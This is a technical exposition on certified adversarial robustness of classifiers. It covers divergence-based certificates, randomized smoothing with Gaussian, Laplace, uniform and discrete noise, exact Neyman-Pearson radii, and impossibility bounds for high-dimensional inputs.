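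According to Rose and Oprea, a family of measures called hockey-stick divergences gives the strongest certificate. For a number β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value of q(S) − β · p(S) over all events S. Setting β to 1 gives TV, and larger values correspond to the differential-privacy condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, with β in place of e^ε. Bounds at two suitably chosen values of β are enough to recover the best certificate possible from the top two probabilities and the set of allowed shifts. These bounds are often hard to calculate, and Rose and Oprea recommend Rényi divergences when the bounds can't be obtained.

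### Changes to the logits

A bound on how far the logits move can replace a measurement of the distance between the label distributions. Let eᵢ be the change in label i's logit, and let the spread be the largest of these changes minus the smallest. Wu and Xu prove that the top label stays the same if the logit gap is greater than the spread.

The proof is that the top label w's lead over rival j changes by e_w − eⱼ, so it can't shrink by more than the spread of the changes. In the review, the logits are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, with a gap of about 0.69 between the top two. If they change by +0.2, +0.5 and −0.1, the spread is 0.6, which is less than the gap, so "positive" must stay on top, and its lead falls to 0.39.

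The spread is a better measure than the largest single change because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the spread. If no logit moves by more than some amount, the spread is at most twice that amount, so a logit gap of more than twice the largest change is always enough to preserve the top label. The rule is the best possible for a given spread, since lowering the top logit by half the gap and raising the runner-up's by the same amount produces a tie with a spread exactly equal to the gap.

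Sometimes the known quantity is the Euclidean length of the vector of logit changes. Kalita and Singh (2026) show in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that a logit gap of more than √2 times this length is enough to preserve the top label. Bounding the top label's change and the rival's change separately would give a factor of 2. The smaller factor is enough because if one change equals the full length, the other must be zero, and their combined effect is greatest when they are equal in size.

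### From logits to total variation

A bound on the spread also gives a bound on TV. At temperature 1, Wu and Xu prove that

TV ≤ tanh(spread/4)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that is close to its input for small values and levels off at 1. At another temperature, the spread has to be divided by that temperature first.

The proof uses the set of labels whose probability rises. This set has total probability P before the change and Q afterwards, so the TV is Q − P. Softmax multiplies each label's probability by the exponential of its logit change and then rescales, so the odds of the set, P/(1 − P), can grow by at most a factor of e^spread. When the odds grow by that factor, Q − P is largest if P and Q lie symmetrically around one half, and it then equals tanh(spread/4).

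Since tanh(x) is at most x for positive x, the TV is at most a quarter of the spread. If no logit moves by more than ε, this gives the earlier bound of ε/2. Wu and Xu prove that the KL divergence is at most spread²/8. This bound holds in both directions because reversing the change leaves the spread the same.

There are now three ways to certify a label from the spread: directly, through TV, or through the exact threshold for KL(q‖p). For two labels, the largest spreads they allow are:

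| Label distribution | Directly from the logit gap | Through KL | Through TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.401 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 4.60 | 3.59 | 2.14 |

At 0.6, the three are almost the same. At 0.99, going through TV loses more than half of the allowed spread, because the tanh bound has to hold for every starting distribution, including those near one half, where probabilities respond most to the logits. A spread of 2.14 could change the probabilities of some distribution by 0.49, but it can only lower a probability of 0.99 to about 0.92. The TV rule uses the larger change even when the prediction is confident.

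The loss keeps growing with confidence because the logit gap has no upper limit, while the probability gap is at most 1. The TV rule therefore never allows a spread of more than about 2.2.

TV can still be the better measure when there are many labels, as in a language model's vocabulary. Suppose a label with a probability of 0.0001 has its logit raised by 3 while all the others stay the same. The spread is 3, far more than the review's logit gap of 0.69, so the spread rule gives no guarantee. But the label's probability rises only to about 0.002, so the TV is about 0.0019. If the individual logit changes are known, checking each rival separately avoids this problem, because a label that starts far behind needs a much larger change to reach the top label.

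### Probabilistic versions of the logit rule

If an input's logit gap is too small for the rule, it might still be useful to know that a flip is unlikely. One attempt starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the logits can move for each unit of change in the input. If the input changes by at most ε, the logits move by at most Lε. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, then gives

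P(flip) ≤ min(1, 2Lε / logit gap)

Kalita and Singh point out that the probabilistic bound adds nothing to the ordinary logit rule. If the logit gap is at most 2Lε, the bound equals 1 and is useless. If the gap is larger, the logit rule already shows that no flip can happen. With a gap of 0.69 and an Lε of 0.3, for example, the bound allows a flip up to 87% of the time, although the true probability is zero.

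The problem is that the bound uses the worst-case movement in place of the average. Markov's inequality could give a new result if the average were known to be much smaller than the worst case. With an average of 0.05, it would limit the probability of a flip to about 14%, even if rare movements were large enough to cause one.

Kalita and Singh propose a method that uses measured logit changes instead of a Lipschitz constant. They apply six mild alterations, such as a slight rotation or JPEG compression, to a set of calibration images. For each image, they record √2 times the length of the largest logit change. With 999 calibration images and a permitted error rate of 1%, the cutoff is the 990th smallest of these values. The method certifies a new image if its logit gap is above the cutoff, without running the model on any altered version of it.

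The chance that a new image is certified and then flips is at most 1%, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration images. Kalita and Singh found no violation of this guarantee in 84 runs. The guarantee is weaker than a usual certificate because it allows some certified images to flip. The 1% is a share of all images, not just the certified ones, so if only 2% of images pass the cutoff, half of those could flip without violating the guarantee.

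## Theorems for altered inputs

An attacker can alter an image in far more ways than anyone could test, so the basic guarantee needs a bound on total variation (TV) that holds for every permitted alteration. An ordinary neural network has no useful bound of this kind, because a tiny change to its input can change its label probabilities greatly. Randomized smoothing provides one by adding noise to the input.

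### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any trained classifier, the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier from it. To label an image, the smoothed classifier works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy and record the label.
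3. Output the most frequent label.

The label distribution gives the probability of each label under the noise. In practice it has to be estimated from a finite number of copies, but the theorems below treat it as known.

Suppose each pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noisy copies of an image then follow a normal distribution centered on that image. If an attacker adds a fixed pattern to the image, the center shifts by that pattern and the shape stays the same. The TV between the two distributions therefore depends only on σ and the Euclidean length of the pattern, so it can be calculated without knowing the image or the base classifier. By the data-processing inequality, the TV between the resulting label distributions can't be larger.

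The length r of the move is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Cohen and colleagues note that when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, a length of 1 could mean changing one pixel by 255 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, 100 pixels by 25 steps each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

The resulting certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still flip on the slightest alteration.

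### Total variation between two Gaussian clouds

The two clouds have the same spread in every direction at right angles to the line between the original image and the altered one, so only the position along that line helps to tell them apart. Each cloud is the denser of the two on its own side of the midpoint. The event whose probability differs most between the two clouds is therefore that a noisy copy falls on the original's side of the midpoint.

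Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The midpoint is r/2 from each center, so this event has probability Φ(r/2σ) for the original cloud and 1 − Φ(r/2σ) for the altered one. The difference is

TV = 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1

The total variation distance is 0.38 for an alteration of length σ. For a small alteration of length r, the exact formula gives about 0.4r/σ. Blum and colleagues use a more general bound, which places the distance only between 0.005r/σ and 4.5r/σ.

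The basic guarantee requires the gap m to be more than twice the TV. Solving for r gives a certified radius:

r < 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/4)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function. An image with label distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has a gap of 0.3 and a radius of 0.38σ.

Since a gap can't exceed 1, this radius never exceeds 2σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 1.35σ. This limit comes from the TV rule and applies even when no alteration of any size can change the smoothed label. That happens when the base classifier gives one label with probability 1 under the noise, because Gaussian noise can produce any input, so the classifier must give that label almost everywhere.

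### From differential privacy to Rényi divergence

The earliest certificates of this kind used differential privacy rather than TV. PixelDP, a method from Lecuyer and colleagues, treats an image as a database whose records are its pixels. A differentially private calculation must produce nearly the same distribution of results when one record in the database changes. PixelDP requires the same stability when the image changes by a limited amount.

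Privacy researchers had already worked out how much noise this takes. For Gaussian noise, any ε up to 1 and any δ, the privacy condition holds for alterations of length up to

r = σε / √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Combining this formula with Lecuyer and colleagues' condition for a stable top label gives a certified radius, with ε and δ chosen to maximize it. For two labels with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this radius is 0.39σ, while the TV rule gives 1.05σ.

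Most of that difference comes from the noise formula, which is loose. When ε is zero, the privacy condition is the basic guarantee, which certifies 1.05σ. The noise formula doesn't cover that case, because the length it allows would be zero.

PixelDP can add noise after one of the network's early layers instead of at the input, provided that the layers before the noise can't amplify a change by more than a known factor. Lecuyer and colleagues also prove that if an output always lies between 0 and b, its average after the input changes is at most e^ε times its original average, plus bδ. The smoothed classifier can therefore average the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies, which keeps information that is lost when only labels are counted.

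Li and colleagues replaced the privacy condition with Rényi divergence. Between two Gaussian clouds a distance r apart, the divergence of order α is αr²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to the threshold for a stable top label gives a radius at every order, and the best order gives the certificate. For 0.9 and 0.1, the best order is about 1.5 and the radius is 1.03σ. In the limit at order 1, which is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, it is 1.01σ. (Cohen and colleagues restate the Rényi formula in an appendix with one exponent wrong, so it is safer to take it from Li and colleagues.)

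Li and colleagues also treat Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. It suits changes measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. For Laplace noise with scale λ, the top label stays the same if that sum is below −λ ln(1 − m). With label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this bound is 1.61λ, compared with 1.10λ from the privacy condition. For two labels, this bound is the best possible, a result Li and colleagues credit to other researchers.

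### The worst possible classifier

For Gaussian noise, Cohen and colleagues found the exact answer. They took the label probabilities on noisy copies of the original input as given and asked which base classifier with those probabilities would be least robust.

The worst-case classifier gives its top label to a region that holds a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the altered cloud. This region consists of the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the altered one. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) compares choosing these points to packing a knapsack, where the items with the most value per unit of weight go in first.

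For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio of the original density to the altered one depends only on position along the line between the centers, and it falls steadily toward the altered image. The designer therefore fills space from behind the original image toward the altered one, until the region holds a fraction p_A of the original cloud. The resulting region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary crosses the line at a signed distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image, with positive values toward the altered image.

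The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, shows that no other region is worse. The proof is an exchange argument:

1. Let S be the half-space, and let T be any other region with the same probability under the original cloud.
2. T leaves out part of S and includes something outside S instead. Under the original cloud, these two parts have the same probability, a.
3. Let t be the altered density divided by the original density at the boundary. This ratio is at most t inside S and at least t outside it.
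4. Under the altered cloud, the part that T leaves out therefore has probability at most t · a, and the part it includes has probability at least t · a.
5. T therefore holds at least as much of the altered cloud as S does.

The altered cloud is centered r further along, so the top label's probability there is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

The same argument in reverse gives the most that a runner-up with probability p_B can grow to. Its worst region is a half-space at the opposite end, and its probability after the alteration is at most

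Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ)

Since Φ is increasing, the top label stays ahead as long as the quantity in the first bracket is larger than the one in the second, which means

r < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This radius is the largest that can be certified from the two probabilities alone. Because p_A and p_B add up to at most 1, the two half-spaces don't overlap, so a single classifier can have both as its regions and assign any other labels to the strip between them. For any alteration longer than the radius, in any direction, there is a classifier of this kind that has the observed label probabilities but whose top label changes under the alteration.

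Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a linear classifier with two labels leaves its output unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For most neural networks, the true radius is probably larger than the certified one.

The exact radius depends on more than the gap. Two labels at 0.65 and 0.35 have a gap of 0.3 and a radius of 0.39σ. With one label at 0.31 and sixty-nine at 0.01, the gap is the same but the radius is 0.92σ. The TV rule gives a radius of 0.38σ in both cases.

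Cohen and colleagues also point to later work that gives the theorem a simpler form. It replaces each label's probability with its normal quantile, and an alteration of length r changes each quantile by at most r/σ. The top label is therefore safe if its quantile exceeds every other by more than 2r/σ. The rule for logits has the same form, since a lead of more than twice the largest change is enough there too. Like the logit gap, the lead in quantiles has no upper limit.

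The theorem adapts easily to software that acts on a probability. A label with probability p stays above a threshold τ for alterations of up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), so a label at 0.9 stays above 0.8 for alterations of up to 0.44σ. Setting τ to one half gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the certificate that uses only the top label's probability, p_A. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), earlier implementations also calculate this radius in practice, because they usually take the runner-up's probability to be 1 − p_A. For label probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), this substitution lowers the radius from 0.39σ to 0.25σ.

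*Position* (2025), a paper on how far certificates make a system secure, rates this worst-case approach as the best performer of the three, ahead of differential privacy and Rényi divergence. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still builds its theory on the same half-space argument.

### Comparing the radii

All of these methods use the same Gaussian noise and the same two label probabilities, so their radii are directly comparable:

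| Method | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, with the standard noise formula | 0.39σ | 0.55σ |
| KL divergence | 1.01σ | 1.80σ |
| Rényi divergence, best order | 1.03σ | 1.91σ |
| TV | 1.05σ | 1.32σ |
| Exact | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |

The TV rule is weaker at high confidence because it doesn't account for how small the runner-up's region is. At a radius of 1.32σ, it allows the runner-up's probability to rise from 1% to 50%. To gain that much, the runner-up would need the whole half-space beyond the midpoint, which already holds about 25% of the original cloud. A region that holds only 1% of the original cloud can grow to 16% at most.

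With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the mismatch is smaller. At a shift of 1.05σ, the half-space beyond the midpoint holds 30% of the original cloud, and the runner-up has 10%. The runner-up's share can grow to 41%, which is not so far from the 50% the rule assumes. For two labels at 0.55 and 0.45, the worst boundary lies almost at the midpoint, and the TV rule and the exact rule both give about 0.125σ.

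With two labels, KL divergence gives a smaller radius than TV until the top label's probability passes about 0.92. It gives only 0.100σ when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but its threshold keeps growing with confidence because making a very improbable label probable takes a large divergence. It still falls short of the exact radius because a limit on KL permits many changes to the cloud that no shift could cause. Rényi divergence has the same weakness, although choosing its order recovers a little of the lost radius.

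### Uniform noise, where the TV rule is exact

With uniform noise, the TV rule is tight. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) works through the case where the noise on each pixel is uniform between −γ and +γ. The noisy copies of the original image are then spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 2γ, and those of the altered image over a second cube of the same size, slightly displaced.

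Wherever the cubes overlap, the two densities are equal, so a label's share of the overlap contributes the same probability before and after. All of the change comes from the parts outside the overlap, and the worst classifier uses them fully:

- It gives the top label everything that only the original image's copies can reach. This region has probability TV before the alteration and zero afterwards.
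- It gives the runner-up everything that only the altered image's copies can reach. This region has probability zero before and TV afterwards.

In the worst case, the top label loses probability equal to the full total variation distance (TV) and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the gap shrinks by exactly 2 · TV. Gaussian distributions don't allow this in general, because every region has some probability under both the original and the shifted distribution. The runner-up can't be the label throughout the half-space beyond the midpoint unless it already had a large share of the original distribution's probability.

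The radius follows from the volume of the overlap. If pixel i changes by vᵢ, the cubes still overlap along a fraction 1 − |vᵢ|/2γ of that side (or not at all, if the change exceeds 2γ). Multiplying these fractions gives the overlap, so

TV = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − |vᵢ|/2γ)

Let r now be the sum of the absolute changes. For a fixed r, the TV is largest when the whole change falls on a single pixel, and it is then r/2γ. Spreading the change over several pixels makes the product larger and the TV smaller. The condition m > 2 · TV becomes

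r < γm

With noise between −64 and +64 and a gap of 0.3, the top label stays the same as long as the pixel changes add up to less than 19.2 steps, for example 19 steps on one pixel or one step on each of 19 pixels. A one-pixel change just above this limit would change the worst-case classifier's top label.

For two labels, the radius γm equals γ(2p_A − 1), the form Lee and colleagues prove. They consider this radius inadequate because it can never exceed γ. However, Yang and colleagues later obtained stronger results on standard image datasets with uniform noise than with Laplace noise.

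Yang and colleagues also found a formula that covers all three kinds of noise when the alteration is measured by the sum of absolute changes. If every pixel receives independent noise from the same symmetric distribution, and the logarithm of its density is concave, the exact radius for two labels is the quantile of the one-pixel noise at p_A. With the standard deviation of the noise held at σ, the formula gives:

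| Noise | Top label at 0.9 | Top label at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.39σ | 1.70σ |
| Gaussian | 1.28σ | 2.33σ |
| Laplace | 1.14σ | 2.77σ |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius of the three at p_A = 0.9 and the smallest at p_A = 0.99, where its radius is close to its ceiling of 1.73σ. The comparison assumes that the base classifier reaches the same p_A under each kind of noise, which it may not.

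The Gaussian radii are the same for the sum of absolute pixel changes as for Euclidean length, because the two measures agree when only one pixel changes. The Euclidean certificate is much stronger, though. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a Euclidean length of 1 but a sum of 100.

### One program for many kinds of noise

Each proof so far relies on the shape of a particular noise distribution. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) presents a method intended to work for any noise. It disregards the shift itself and uses only some limits on how much the shifted noise distribution differs from the original.

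The method has three steps:

1. Choose one or more f-divergences. For each, find the largest value between the noise around the original image and the noise around any permitted alteration.
2. Replace the set of shifted noise distributions with a larger set, which contains every distribution that satisfies those limits.
3. Find the smallest lead that the top label could have over the runner-up anywhere in the larger set.

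A certificate for the larger set is valid because that set contains every distribution a real alteration can produce. The certificate may be smaller than necessary because the set also contains distributions that no alteration can produce.

The last step is the search that Rose and Oprea use. Although the noise may cover hundreds of thousands of pixels, the search needs only the changed probabilities q_A, q_B and q_C of the top label, the runner-up and everything else:

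minimize q_A − q_B, subject to D_f(q‖p) ≤ limit for each chosen f

Here p is (p_A, p_B, 1 − p_A − p_B). The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the global minimum. A positive minimum certifies the label. A related theorem uses more information about the base classifier's behavior across the noise than these two probabilities, which can give a larger certificate.

With KL as the only limit, the program reproduces the KL radii in the earlier table, and with TV it reproduces the TV radii. To reach the exact radius it needs hockey-stick divergences. By the definition of the hockey-stick divergence H_β, every label obeys

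q(label) ≤ β · p(label) + H_β

Suppose two labels have scores of 0.99 and 0.01, and the input undergoes a Gaussian alteration of length 2σ. At β = 1, the divergence is the total variation distance, 0.68, so the runner-up's score can be at most 0.01 + 0.68 = 0.69. This limit is above one half, so it doesn't rule out a flip. At β = 14.2, the divergence falls to 0.23 and the limit to 14.2 × 0.01 + 0.23 = 0.37. The top label therefore keeps a score of at least 0.63 and remains on top.

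The value 14.2 is the ratio of the two densities at the boundary of the runner-up's worst half-space. A hockey-stick divergence is largest on the region where the density ratio exceeds β. With β = 14.2, that region is the half-space from the Neyman-Pearson argument, so the limit of 0.37 is the true worst case. With more than two labels, the top label and the runner-up may have different boundaries, so Dvijotham and colleagues' theorem needs two values of β.

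According to an appendix to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, these divergences are hard to estimate, so Dvijotham and colleagues used them only for Gaussian noise. For other noise, Yang and colleagues found the framework's radii too loose in practice. With Laplace noise and the same training, a direct calculation certified more than the framework did.

In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use the link between hockey-stick divergences and differential privacy to restate the Neyman-Pearson certificate in privacy terms. Their version covers noise added during training as well as to the input. Such training has many noisy steps, and privacy research has good tools for combining them.

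### Tight certificates for discrete data

Some inputs have values that can't change by small amounts. For example, an attacker can only flip a pixel in a black-and-white image, so the natural measure of change is the number of flipped pixels.

Lee and colleagues use noise that keeps each pixel with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. To find the worst classifier, they group all possible noisy images by density ratio and add the groups to the top label's region in order, starting with the best ratio, as in the Gaussian case.

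Suppose that each black-and-white pixel keeps its value with probability 0.8 and flips with probability 0.2, and that the attacker flips one pixel. Only the noisy value of that pixel matters, so there are two groups:

| Noisy value of the attacked pixel | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Its original value | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The opposite value | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the top label has probability 0.9 before the attack. The worst-case classifier assigns the top label to the whole first group, whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 under the attack. The remaining 0.1 comes from the second group, where the attack turns each 0.1 of probability into 0.4. The top label therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and remains the most likely label.

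The TV rule can't certify this label because the TV is 0.6, which allows the label's probability to fall from 0.9 to 0.3. But a label with probability 0.9 can't lie entirely within the region that loses probability, and the part outside that region must gain probability.

With two flipped pixels there are three groups, in which both, one or neither of the attacked pixels keep their original values. A top label with probability 0.9 could then fall to 0.30, so its certified radius is one pixel. It would need a probability above about 0.969 to survive two flips.

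The same procedure works at full size because there are few groups. Lee and colleagues prove that only the number of altered pixels matters, and that a noisy image's group depends only on how many of its pixels differ from the original and how many from the altered version. A 28-by-28 image therefore has at most 785², or about 616,000, groups, compared with 2^784 possible noisy images. The thresholds can be computed once and stored in a table.

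These certificates are exact if nothing else is known about the base classifier, but they can be larger if more is known. Lee and colleagues show this for decision trees, whose structure rules out some of the worst-case regions.

### A converse

The basic guarantee is that if the TV is small enough, then for every base classifier, every input with a gap of more than g keeps its label under every permitted alteration. Blum and colleagues also proved a result in the other direction, which limits how well any noise distribution can provide this kind of guarantee.

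- If the TV between the original and shifted noise is at most g/2 for every permitted alteration, the promise holds.
- If the promise holds, the TV is at most g for every permitted alteration.

To prove the converse, suppose that some alteration has a TV of more than g, and let S be the event whose probability falls the most. Blum and colleagues construct a randomized classifier with labels 0 and 1. Its probability of outputting 1 is higher by one half inside S than outside it, and they choose these two probabilities so that label 1 has probability one half on the altered image.

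S is more probable on the original image than on the altered one, and the difference equals the TV. This makes label 1 more probable on the original image by half the TV. The two labels tie on the altered image, so label 1 leads label 0 by the full TV on the original. This gap is more than g, so the guarantee applies to the original image. But the tie-breaking rule picks label 0 on the altered image, so the top label changes and the guarantee fails.

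The factor of two between the results comes from this construction. In the worst case for the basic guarantee, the gap shrinks by 2 · TV, but with Blum and colleagues' classifier it shrinks by only half as much. A classifier that always output 1 inside S and never outside it would lose the full 2 · TV, but depending on how probable S is, it might not end in a tie or a flip. Blum and colleagues' classifier can always be adjusted to end in a tie, whatever the noise.

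Neither result can be improved without knowing more about the noise. Uniform noise needs a TV of at most g/2, because in the worst case the top label loses probability equal to the TV and the runner-up gains the same amount. At the other extreme, suppose the noise brightens a pixel by an exponentially distributed amount, and the attacker can also only brighten it. After the attack, the lowest noisy values no longer occur, and the rest become more probable by the same factor. The top label can lose the values that disappeared, whose total probability is the TV, but the runner-up has no new values to gain, and the common factor can't change the order of the labels. A gap larger than the TV is therefore enough, so the guarantee holds for any TV below g.

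Gaussian noise lies between these two cases. Inputs are hardest to protect when their top two probabilities lie symmetrically around one half, and the exact radius for them is σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + g/2). At that radius, the TV is 0.050 when g is 0.1, almost exactly half of g, and 0.76 when g is 0.98, slightly closer to g than to half of g.

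## Impossibility theorems for high-dimensional inputs

The Gaussian certificates cover changes up to a certain Euclidean length, while the usual attack limits the change to each pixel value. If an image has d pixel values and each changes by ε, the total change has Euclidean length ε√d. A certificate with Euclidean radius r therefore covers per-value changes of only up to r/√d.

A color image has three values per pixel, so a 32-by-32 image has 3,072 values and a 224-by-224 image has 150,528. If the noise has a standard deviation of 127.5 steps, half the 0-to-255 scale, and the top label has a probability of 0.99 under it, the exact certificate gives both images a Euclidean radius of 297 steps. Dividing by the square root of the number of values, about 55 and 388, gives a per-value radius of 5.4 steps for the small image and 0.76 for the large one. A per-value radius below one step covers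 no altered images, because pixel values are whole numbers and any alteration changes at least one of them by a full step or more.

With the same noise, certifying the small image against 8 steps per value requires the top label to have a probability of about 0.9998. For the large image, the combined probability of all other labels would have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁰, which no feasible number of samples could establish.

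### A lower bound for every noise distribution

Blum and colleagues proved that changing the noise distribution can't avoid this growth. They start from their converse, which limits the total variation (TV) distance to g if the noise protects every input with a gap above g. Their main theorem shows how large such noise must be:

E‖η‖² ≥ (ε² · d^(2−2/p) / 800) · (1 − g)/g²

Here η is the list of d noise values, and the left-hand side is the average of the sum of their squares. The attacker can change the input by at most ε in ℓp norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change when p is 2 and the largest change to any single value when p is infinite.

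Dividing by d gives the mean squared noise per value, which scales as d^(1−2/p). The exponent is zero for Euclidean changes (p = 2), so the noise needn't grow with d. For per-value changes (p = ∞) the exponent is one, so the variance must grow in proportion to d and the standard deviation in proportion to √d.

The table applies the theorem to changes of 8 steps per value and a gap above 0.5, and compares it with the Gaussian noise that would be enough for the same guarantee:

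| | 32-by-32 image | 224-by-224 image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Least noise per value, any distribution | 22 steps | 155 steps |
| Gaussian noise that is enough | 657 steps | 4,600 steps |

The two bounds differ by a factor of about 30, because Blum and colleagues did not try to optimize their constants. But both grow as √d, so no other noise can improve on Gaussian noise by more than a constant factor at a given gap.

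A second theorem shows that the average noise cannot come from only a few very noisy values. For at least 99% of the values, the mean squared noise must be at least a constant times ε²d(1 − g)/g². The proof removes the noisiest value and applies the main theorem to the rest, which must still withstand the same per-value changes. It repeats this until only 1% of the values remain.

The second theorem also covers noise drawn independently for each value from a single distribution. For per-value changes, there must be some size s that the noise exceeds with probability at least (cε(1 − g)/(sg))², where c is a fixed constant. The inequality has to hold at only one s, so sufficiently wide Gaussian noise satisfies it despite its light tails. Blum and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the distribution must be heavy-tailed.

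### The proof in one dimension

For a one-dimensional input, suppose shifting the noise by ε changes its distribution by at most g in total variation (TV) distance. If g is small, no short interval can hold much of the noise's probability.

1. Take the event that the noise is at most b. After the shift, its probability is the original probability that the noise is at most b − ε. The difference is the probability that the noise lies between b − ε and b, so no interval of length ε can hold more than g. (Blum and colleagues prove this by a longer route, dividing the whole line into such intervals.)
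2. It takes at most 2τ/ε + 1 of these intervals to cover the range from −τ to τ. The noise therefore falls in that range with probability at most (2τ/ε + 1)g.
3. Otherwise its size is greater than τ, so its average size is at least τ(1 − g − 2τg/ε).
4. This is largest at τ = ε(1 − g)/(4g), where it equals ε(1 − g)²/(8g).

For a shift of 8 steps and a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, the noise must have an average size of at least 8.1 steps. Uniform noise between −40 and +40 steps has exactly this TV and an average size of 20 steps.

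The bound is weak when g is close to 1, so Blum and colleagues derive a second from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean. Together, the two bounds imply that the mean squared noise is at least (ε²/200) · (1 − g)/g².

### From one value to many

For an image, the one-dimensional result applies to the noise along any single direction. Changing each of its d values by +ε or −ε is allowed and moves the image a distance of ε√d, so the noise along the direction of that change must have a mean square of at least (ε²d/200) · (1 − g)/g².

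The proof needs many such directions at right angles to one another. With four values, these sign patterns work:

(+, +, +, +), (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −), (+, −, −, +)

Any two of the four sign patterns agree in two places and disagree in two, so they are perpendicular. Each pattern can be extended to eight signs in two ways, by appending either an exact copy or a copy with every sign flipped, which gives eight perpendicular patterns. Repeating this step gives d perpendicular patterns of d signs whenever d is a power of two.

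By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of the noise is the sum of its squared components along these directions. Each of the d components has a mean square proportional to ε²d, so the mean squared length is proportional to ε²d². If d is not a power of two, the proof uses only the largest power of two below it, which is more than d/2. This weakens the bound by at most a factor of four, so the constant 200 becomes 800.

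### Whether the noise destroys the image

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out the useful information in a high-dimensional image. Their theorem doesn't prove this, because it doesn't cover how much noise a classifier can tolerate.

One of their own experiments is a counterexample of sorts. They enlarged small photographs from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and increased the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. The accuracy curves for the three sizes were similar, which they take as support for the √d rule. But this also means that doubling the noise did little extra harm when the image was twice as wide, because an enlarged image repeats its information and averaging four noisy copies of the same value halves the noise. Real high-resolution photographs also have some redundancy, though less than enlarged ones.

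*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* includes accuracy in its impossibility result, which Yang and colleagues proved independently. They ask for noise with two properties:

- **Robustness:** if a label has probability of at least 1/2 + Lε, no change smaller than ε can take it below 1/2.
- **Accuracy:** for any two images at least 1 apart, the TV between their noisy versions is more than ℓ.

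Good noise has a small L and a large ℓ. For per-value changes of order 1/√d or more, the ratio L/ℓ must be at least a constant times the smaller of 1/ε and √d. At ε = 1/√d, the required lead over one half, Lε, is therefore at least a constant fraction of ℓ. A label needs a substantial lead even for this tiny radius, unless the noise makes some pairs of images nearly indistinguishable. Gaussian noise achieves a ratio of order √d, so it is again optimal up to a constant.

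The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to noise distributions that must roughly preserve distances, with TV as the distance between distributions. It then uses cotype, a number from the theory of Banach spaces that describes how lengths grow when vectors are added with random signs. Take d changes, each altering a different pixel value by 1. Added together with random signs, they still change no value by more than 1. In the space where TV measures distance, adding d vectors of equal length with random signs gives an average length of at least a constant times √d. No map can reconcile the two without distorting distances, and the distortion grows with d. (The paper prints the inequality that defines cotype the wrong way round.)

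Yang and colleagues call their accuracy condition relatively weak, because violating it even once means that the noise hides an entire direction of change. For per-value distance, though, the condition is quite demanding. Two images are 1 apart if a single value changes from black to white, and classification rarely depends on that change. Photographs of a cat and a truck differ in most of their values, so the Euclidean distance between them also grows roughly as √d, and noise that grows at the same rate need not make them indistinguishable. The theorem rules out preserving every difference between images, which is more than classification requires.

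### What both results assume

Both results apply to certificates that use only the label probabilities under noise and must hold for any base classifier with those probabilities. Both also assume that every input receives noise from the same distribution. Standard certificates fit this description; *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* expresses the certificate as a function of only the label's probability and the set of permitted changes. Yang and colleagues prove their result for two labels, but note that it also applies to current methods for more labels, which consider only the top two.

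Getting around these limits takes either further information about the base classifier or a different way of adding noise.

### A second noise distribution

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the top label's probability under a second kind of noise. The worst-case classifier must then match both probabilities. Fewer classifiers can do so, so the certificate is never smaller and may be larger.

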